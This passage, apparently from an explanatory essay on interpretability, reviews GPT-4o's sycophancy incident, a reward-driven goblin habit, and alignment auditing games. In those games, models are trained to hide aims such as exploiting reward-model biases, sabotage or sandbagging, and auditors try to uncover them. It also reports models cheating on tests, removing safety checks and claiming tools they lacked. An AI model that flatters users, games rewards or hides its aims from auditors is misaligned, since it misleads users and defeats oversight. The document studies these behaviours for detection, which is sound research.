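The preferred answer changes once the ratings count for more than a third of the total. Two adjustments that each added 10 percentage points to the ratings' share could therefore look harmless separately but favour flattery when combined.

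The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But the user trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just added to the reward, so it was poorly suited to catching a model that pleased people too much. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but its release process had no test for it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

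OpenAI noticed the problem over the following weekend from early use and users' reactions. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

Observers of a deployed product can establish when its behaviour changed. If the change arrives with an update and disappears when the company withdraws it, the update is very probably the cause. This evidence is still imperfect, because users choose what to ask and start looking for examples once a story spreads. In this case OpenAI had also changed the instructions the night before it began the rollback.

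Observing the updated model cannot show which part of the update was responsible, because all the parts were introduced together. To find out, OpenAI would have to train versions that differ only in whether they include the new reward. OpenAI describes no such comparison, and says only that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It also reports no examination of the model's features, so its explanation covers the rewards but not what changed inside the model.

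### Goblins

OpenAI had better evidence a year later, when it investigated why its models mentioned goblins so often. *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the mentions to a reward for the "Nerdy" personality, a style that users could select in ChatGPT. Use of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and staff noticed that the Nerdy style accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of all other styles combined.

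Those figures alone could not establish the cause, because people who choose a nerdy style may talk about fantasy games more often, and the instructions for the style called for playful language. OpenAI therefore compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI checked, the Nerdy reward tended to give higher scores to answers with either word. Differences between users cannot explain this, because the tasks were the same.

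OpenAI had applied the reward only to answers in the Nerdy style, yet during training, mentions of goblins increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without that style. One likely cause is a loop in which the model's own answers, including those that mentioned goblins, became examples for later training. OpenAI found many such examples in the training data for GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy style but mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had spread as well.

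OpenAI retired the style in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction not to mention goblins to its coding product. The investigation explains where the habit came from, but not what changed inside the model or why a style rewarded under one instruction carried over to answers without that instruction.

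### Surprise and knowledge of the mechanism

Developers can fail to predict a model's behaviour for reasons other than not knowing how it works. Few people would be surprised that rewarding approval produces flattery, and OpenAI already knew of the risk but did not test for it. Someone who fully understood GPT-4o's mechanism could have made the same mistake by never asking what the new reward would do.

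A model's behaviour can be predicted well without knowing the mechanism behind it. Li and colleagues could estimate where a model would misbehave from distances between activations, without following any of the steps that lead to an answer. Once OpenAI had found the goblin reward, more goblins were easy to predict, but the internal change was no better understood. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for some recent conduct by its agents.

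Even a partial account of the mechanism can help with prediction. After the persona study, OpenAI suggested asking what sort of person would excel at a training task and how that person would behave elsewhere. If training on bad health advice strengthens a bad character, training on good behaviour in health conversations might strengthen a good one. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) found roughly this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction only in health conversations, and the model also did better on tests of deception and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring to get a high score) that were unrelated to health. The result fits the persona account, although the researchers say it surprised them at first. They measured the model's behaviour, not its features.

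The rough prediction is also less reliable for reward hacking. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o to cheat on programming tests, it scored zero on their main test of misalignment, as did a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat by itself. But both models became more likely to remove safety checks and to claim results from tools they did not have. The toxic persona feature became more active in the cheating GPT-4o, though by less than in the openly malicious models. Raising this feature in the original GPT-4o made the model remove more safety checks but did not make it lie about tools. The model lied about tools when they instead raised a feature that is active on conversations in which one character deceives another.

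## Tests in which the right explanation is known beforehand

OpenAI's researchers had good evidence that a persona feature drove GPT-4o's misbehaviour, but they had no known correct answer to compare their explanation with. This is a general problem in interpretability, because a false explanation can sound as plausible as a true one and even get a similar score. To measure how often a method is right, researchers need a model with a hidden property that somebody already knows. They usually train a model to behave oddly, then give it to auditors who don't know what it was trained to do.

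### A model with a hidden aim

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a test of this kind, called an auditing game, in March 2025. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the team trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study was said to have found 52 biases shared by all reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The team then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

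To win, an auditor had to find the aim behind all the odd habits, which was to exploit errors in reward models, and not just notice a single habit such as the chocolate.

Three of the four teams won. They could examine the model's parameters and search its training data, while the losing team could only send the model prompts. Because the losing team lacked both kinds of access, the result does not show how much examining the parameters helped.

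Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* repeated the game in July 2025 with AI agents as the auditors. A single agent won 13 per cent of the time, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents won 42 per cent. These rates may be too high, because Anthropic had also used the game to develop the agents. Anthropic found that interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning.

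However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents could win with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents but failed with one trained on other text. The autoencoder may therefore have been mostly an elaborate way to search for the incriminating documents.

### Auditing without the training data

In a real audit, there may be no incriminating documents to find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore replayed the game with tools trained only on general text. These included a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words, and a sparse autoencoder. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it did not know about the published game.

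Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with the natural language autoencoder, but without access to the training data, found the hidden aim in 12 to 15 per cent of runs. Agents without the autoencoder succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read descriptions of the model's activations in which this was identified as a known reward-model bias. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the model's habits.

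The method's verbaliser, the part that writes the descriptions, started as a copy of the audited model, so its parameters already contained information about the Oxford study. This advantage is fair, because a developer could do the same with any of its own models. The choice of layer is a bigger concern, because auditors of an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which one to read. The researchers read activations just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. The descriptions from a verbaliser trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models.

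The natural language autoencoder also gave no advantage when agents could search only the pre-training text. The agents often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. They did worse when they could search all the training data, because they focused mostly on data from the later stages of training.

### Fifty-six models to audit

A method that works on one model may fail on others. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods.

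The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model, usually had one extra tool, and made ten guesses at the end. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with varied prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
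| Writing the start of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools uses the model's activations. Without a second model to write the prompts, these tools did no better than ordinary chat.

Tools that read or change activations helped on only some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. With the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3.5 points on document-trained models and 3.8 points on the others. Honesty steering did badly partly because it made models admit to faults they did not have, which led the agent to pursue false leads.

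With a sparse autoencoder, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 with chat alone. But with two of the prompting tools, it found the bias in 15 of 16 runs. In another case, the model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only gave the answers the tests expected. The autoencoder provided a useful clue, an active feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. Low success rates therefore partly reflect how well the agent uses the evidence.

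All 56 models had something to find, so AuditBench does not measure how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model. In a smaller test by Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but the three models had not been trained in concealment, and two harmless models are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

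### Traces of narrow training

A planted behaviour may also be easier to find than a natural one. Minder, Dumas and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a narrow subject often changes a model's activations even on unrelated text (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025).

They ran 10,000 passages of ordinary text through each model before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five token positions $j$, they averaged the change in the residual stream $h$ at the middle layer:

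$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000}\left(h_{i,j}^{\text{after}} - h_{i,j}^{\text{before}}\right).$$

The researchers then translated this average change into tokens. They also scaled it up and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answered everyday requests. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the tokens included "culinary". When the researchers asked the same model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, adding the scaled-up change made it write about cakes.

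The study covered 33 fine-tuned models. Twenty had learned false facts, six had learned harmful advice, six played a game in which they hid a word, and one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers. Agents running on GPT-5 had to work out the purpose of each model's training. Some agents received the tokens and the altered answers, while others received only ordinary answers to the same requests. Another language model graded their conclusions from 1 to 5.

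| Agent | Extra prompts allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the traces | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the traces | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without the traces | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent could often get a grade of 2 by naming only the general subject, such as baking, so the 91 per cent does not mean that it usually recovered the details of what the model had learned. Still, an agent that sent no prompts did much better than one that sent 50.

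Minder and colleagues think the traces are a kind of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by making cake-related words more likely everywhere. To test this, they reset the fine-tuned model's activations to the original model's values along the direction in which fine-tuning had changed them. This made predictions worse on the fine-tuning text in all three models they tested, and better on ordinary text in two of them.

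Adding ordinary text to the fine-tuning data weakened the traces, even with only one ordinary passage for every ten documents. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The broad fine-tuning that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no trace.

The researchers therefore warn that narrowly trained models may be unrealistic substitutes for models with ordinary training. A tool that does well on them may be detecting a side effect of how researchers made the test. AuditBench's results are consistent with this warning. Internal tools helped on some of the models trained on documents about a single behaviour, but hardly at all on those trained on conversations, half of which were ordinary. The two groups also differed in other ways, so the ordinary conversations may not explain the difference in results.

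### Explanations that fail on wider data

A label can also fit everything in a test but fail outside it. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B to exploit the same reward-model biases as Anthropic's model, then searched for sparse autoencoder features that were active in its answers. One feature was active when the model added a country's population in brackets, used needless decimal places, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. It was also active on the invented documents about the Oxford study. "Exploiting reward-model biases" seems an obvious label for this feature.

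When the researchers examined the feature in the original Llama model on a large collection of ordinary chats, it was active mainly on technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms. The label might still be right for the retrained model, since training may have given an old feature a new use. But an auditor who found the feature active in an unfamiliar model could not conclude that the model was exploiting a reward model, because the conversation might be about chemistry. Researchers caught the mislabelled addition features in Claude and year features in GPT-2 because they could list the possible inputs and knew the right answers.

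Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues also knew the model's secret when they found their feature. They ran no auditing game and are unsure whether the feature would have helped anyone who did not know the secret. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game in which one team examined ten models to find those that deliberately did badly on tests. Sparse autoencoders and some other methods looked promising only after the game, when the researchers knew which models these were. The researchers do not count this as strong evidence that the methods would have worked during the game.

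### What a claim about a mechanism has to show

Nobody has the answer key for ChatGPT's models, so researchers also need standards that work without one. Barez and colleagues propose five.

| Standard | What researchers have to show |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | The parts they call important have large effects when someone changes them |
| Completeness | The parts account for most of the behaviour across the relevant prompts |
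| Stability | The finding survives a new random start, small changes in settings and rewording of the prompts |
| Causal validity | The behaviour needs these parts, the parts can produce it alone, and changing them leaves other behaviours mostly intact |
| Human interpretability | People predict the model's behaviour or fix its errors better with the explanation than without it |

For causal validity, suppose $M$ is a score for how well the model performs the behaviour. Barez and colleagues define

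$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(\text{parts off})}{M(\text{whole model})}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M(\text{only these parts on})}{M(\text{whole model})},$$

using averages over many prompts. The 26-head circuit that chooses between Mary and John in GPT-2 has a sufficiency of 0.87. Its three name-mover heads, which have backups, have a necessity of only 0.05.

Specificity is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of the effects on that behaviour and a set of others. If changing a part lowers the target score by 3 and two unrelated scores by 0.5 and 2.5, its specificity is 3/(3 + 0.5 + 2.5), or 0.5. Barez and colleagues recommend comparing such results with those for random sets of the same number of parts. They report that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour.

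The first four standards mainly test whether researchers have found the right parts, and are weaker tests of what those parts mean. The Llama feature could pass all four for the bias-exploiting model and still have a misleading label. The fifth standard is a better test of meaning, because a wrong label should lead people to make wrong predictions on new prompts, but it is also the most expensive to test because it requires studies with people. Barez and colleagues admit that the thresholds for success are partly arbitrary and that other measures could be equally valid.

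Several benchmarks let researchers compare methods on shared tasks. MIB scores proposed circuits, and RAVEL tests whether a method can locate a particular concept in the model. Suppose a method seems to have located where a model represents a city's country. Copying that part of the activation from a prompt about Tokyo to one about Paris should make the model place Paris in Japan, without changing its answers about the Eiffel Tower. Researchers can score the result without knowing the whole mechanism because people agree on these facts. SAEBench evaluates sparse autoencoders, and AxBench measures how well methods steer a model towards a chosen concept.

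These tasks have an agreed output, but the mechanism that produces it is not known. Two different circuits could pass the same MIB task, as the overlapping explanations of GPT-2 suggest.

### Planted and natural behaviours

One objection to auditing games is that researchers plant the behaviours. Ordinary training mixes many aims and kinds of data, so an unwanted habit may be spread more thinly through the model than a planted one. The study of narrow fine-tuning supports this objection, and the AuditBench paper and Anthropic's report on its auditing agents both list it as a limitation.

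The main defence of planting behaviours in a model is that nobody can count what an audit missed without knowing what was there. If an audit of ChatGPT finds nothing, the model may be harmless or the audit may have failed. If researchers planted a behaviour and the audit misses it, they know the audit failed. They can also reasonably give failures more weight than successes, because a method that cannot find an artificially obvious behaviour will probably struggle with a subtle one. This reasoning is weaker for AuditBench, whose models were trained not to confess and may in that respect be harder to audit than a model with a natural fault.

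Researchers can also make planted behaviours more realistic. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues argue that exploiting reward models is a real problem, and GPT-4o's flattery in 2025 came partly from a badly chosen reward. Their model learned to exploit five biases that they had left out of the later training, which suggests it had learned something more general than a list of habits. Another option is to add ordinary text to the training data. In one small Llama model, this removed the traces but also made the model learn the false facts less well.

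A more direct reply is to test explanations of behaviour that nobody planted. A natural language autoencoder helped to explain Claude Opus 4.6's replies in Russian. But this is a single case chosen after the event, so it does not show how often the autoencoder's descriptions lead to the right cause.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested this kind of explanation more systematically. An automated system found unexpected behaviour in language models, edited the prompts and recorded whether the behaviour changed. These outcomes served as the known answers, which agents had to predict. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than those that only read the conversation. The advantage found for natural language autoencoders in the auditing game therefore did not extend to this test of natural behaviour. This does not contradict the auditing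 result, because predicting the effect of an edited prompt is a different task from finding a hidden aim.
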